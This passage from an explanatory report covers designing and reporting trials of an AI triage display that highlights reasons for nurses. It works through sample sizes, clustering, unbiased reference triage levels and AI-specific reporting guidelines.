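Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of critically ill patients that nurses place at level 1 or 2 in the two arms. In the TriageGO departments, this share rose from 78.8% to 83.1%. With those figures, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.307 ÷ 0.00185, or about 1,300 critically ill patients per arm. If 3% of arrivals are critically ill, each arm needs about 43,000 visits.

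That is probably too few for this trial. The 4.3-point rise followed the introduction of the score and its reasons together, and highlights alone may well add less.

| Rise to detect | Critically ill patients per arm | Visits per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 78.8% to 83.1% | 1,300 | 43,000 |
| 83.1% to 85.1% | 5,200 | 175,000 |
| 83.1% to 84.1% | 21,500 | 717,000 |

Large comparisons of triage systems are possible. Boğa randomized 18,000 adults equally among three systems. But if 3% of patients were critically ill, each group of 6,000 would include only 180 of them, enough to detect a rise of about 11 points.

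Clustering raises the required sample size further. Patients of the same nurse tend to get similar treatment, so 50 patients from one nurse provide less information than one patient from each of 50 nurses. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of relevant patients per nurse and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between nurses. With 50 critically ill patients per nurse and an invented ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.49, and 43,000 visits become about 65,000. Departments differ too, so the trial should randomize nurses within each department instead of assigning each display to whole departments.

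Randomizing each visit would avoid much of this problem, but every nurse would then use both displays. A nurse who learned from the highlights to take fast breathing seriously might do so for the next patient even without the highlights, which would make the difference between the displays look smaller than it is.

A trial needs fewer visits if it concentrates on the patients for whom the display could matter. Suppose that nurses initially give an urgent level to 79 of every 100 critically ill patients, and the model correctly rates about 10 of the other 21 as urgent. Nurses move 4 of those 10 to an urgent level when they see the score alone, and 5 when they also see highlights. Among all critically ill patients, the share given an urgent level is then 83% with the score alone and 84% with highlights, and detecting that difference takes over 700,000 visits per arm. Among the patients like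 those 10, the shares are 40% and 50%, and detecting the difference takes about 384 such patients per arm, or 128,000 visits.

This comparison is fair only if nurses in both arms assign a triage level before seeing the screen and the model disagrees with them about equally often in each arm. The trial must also count patients whom nurses moved to level 2 because of the highlights but who were not critically ill.

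If a trial is impossible, there is another way to test a tool that sends alerts only above a set risk. *DEPLOYR* suggests comparing patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should be very similar apart from the alert. This can show whether the alert as a whole helps near the threshold, but not whether the highlighted findings contribute.

### Setting the correct level without the AI

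All of these tests need a correct level to compare with the nurse's. Anyone who sees the AI's output before setting the correct level may choose one closer to that output, which would make the tool look better than it is. For simulated cases, experienced triage nurses can set the levels separately, using only the facts available at the desk, before the testers write any scores.

With real patients, outcomes are one reference. Levin and colleagues count death in hospital or admission to intensive care as critical illness, and count surgery as an emergency if it takes place within 12 hours of the decision about where the patient goes next. These events are easy to count, but they don't include patients who shouldn't wait but later recover, such as someone in severe pain from a kidney stone.

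The display can also change the outcomes. In a hospital trial of CONCERN, a warning system that uses nurses' records, monitored patients were roughly 25% more likely to move to intensive care, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. If highlights had a similar effect in a triage trial, the two arms would have different groups of "critically ill" patients, and comparing percentages within those groups could mislead. Reviewers who don't know which display the nurse used should also judge how ill the patients were on arrival.

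Experts who review old records often disagree, and they may use information from later in the visit. The RemEDy project plans to have experts watch triage as it happens in seven Swiss departments and record the correct level and the reasons for any error. Each expert needs at least five years of emergency triage experience and will practice on shared scenarios first. For a display trial, the observer should record a level before the nurse's screen shows any advice, and a second observer should cover some of the same patients to measure how often the two observers agree.

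Live observation is slow, and nurses may be more careful when someone is watching. RemEDy expects to recruit about ten patients per working day. At that rate, 43,000 visits would take 4,300 working days. Observers are better suited to a smaller study comparing how often nurses assign the wrong level, whatever the level. RemEDy calculates that detecting a fall in that rate from 30% to 20% takes 294 patients per group, before adjusting for clustering. A display trial could use observers to check a sample of all patients and use outcomes to assess the rare critical cases.

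### What a published study should report

DECIDE-AI is the reporting guideline for small, early studies in which an AI system influences real care. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should report which version of the system they tested, its inputs, how it handled missing data, how its output appeared to users, and any changes to it during the study.

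Under the guideline, the nurses are a study population, so a report should describe their experience and training, how often they agreed with the tool, why they did not follow it when they disagreed, and whether they changed their minds after seeing its advice. Researchers also have to report significant errors, how often these occurred and any harm to patients.

Vasey and colleagues warn that following the checklist doesn't make a study good. It doesn't require researchers to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the score, so a before-and-after study like TriageGO's could satisfy every item.

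Later stages of testing have their own guidelines. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, SPIRIT-AI covers a trial's plan, including how staff will handle the system's inputs and outputs, and CONSORT-AI covers its results, including an analysis of errors. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) describes the CONCERN trial, which was reported using CONSORT and its extensions for AI, for trials that randomize groups, and for trials in everyday care. A triage trial that randomized nurses would need CONSORT and the same extensions. Its report should also include the screens, the rule that chose the highlights, and separate results for right and wrong scores.
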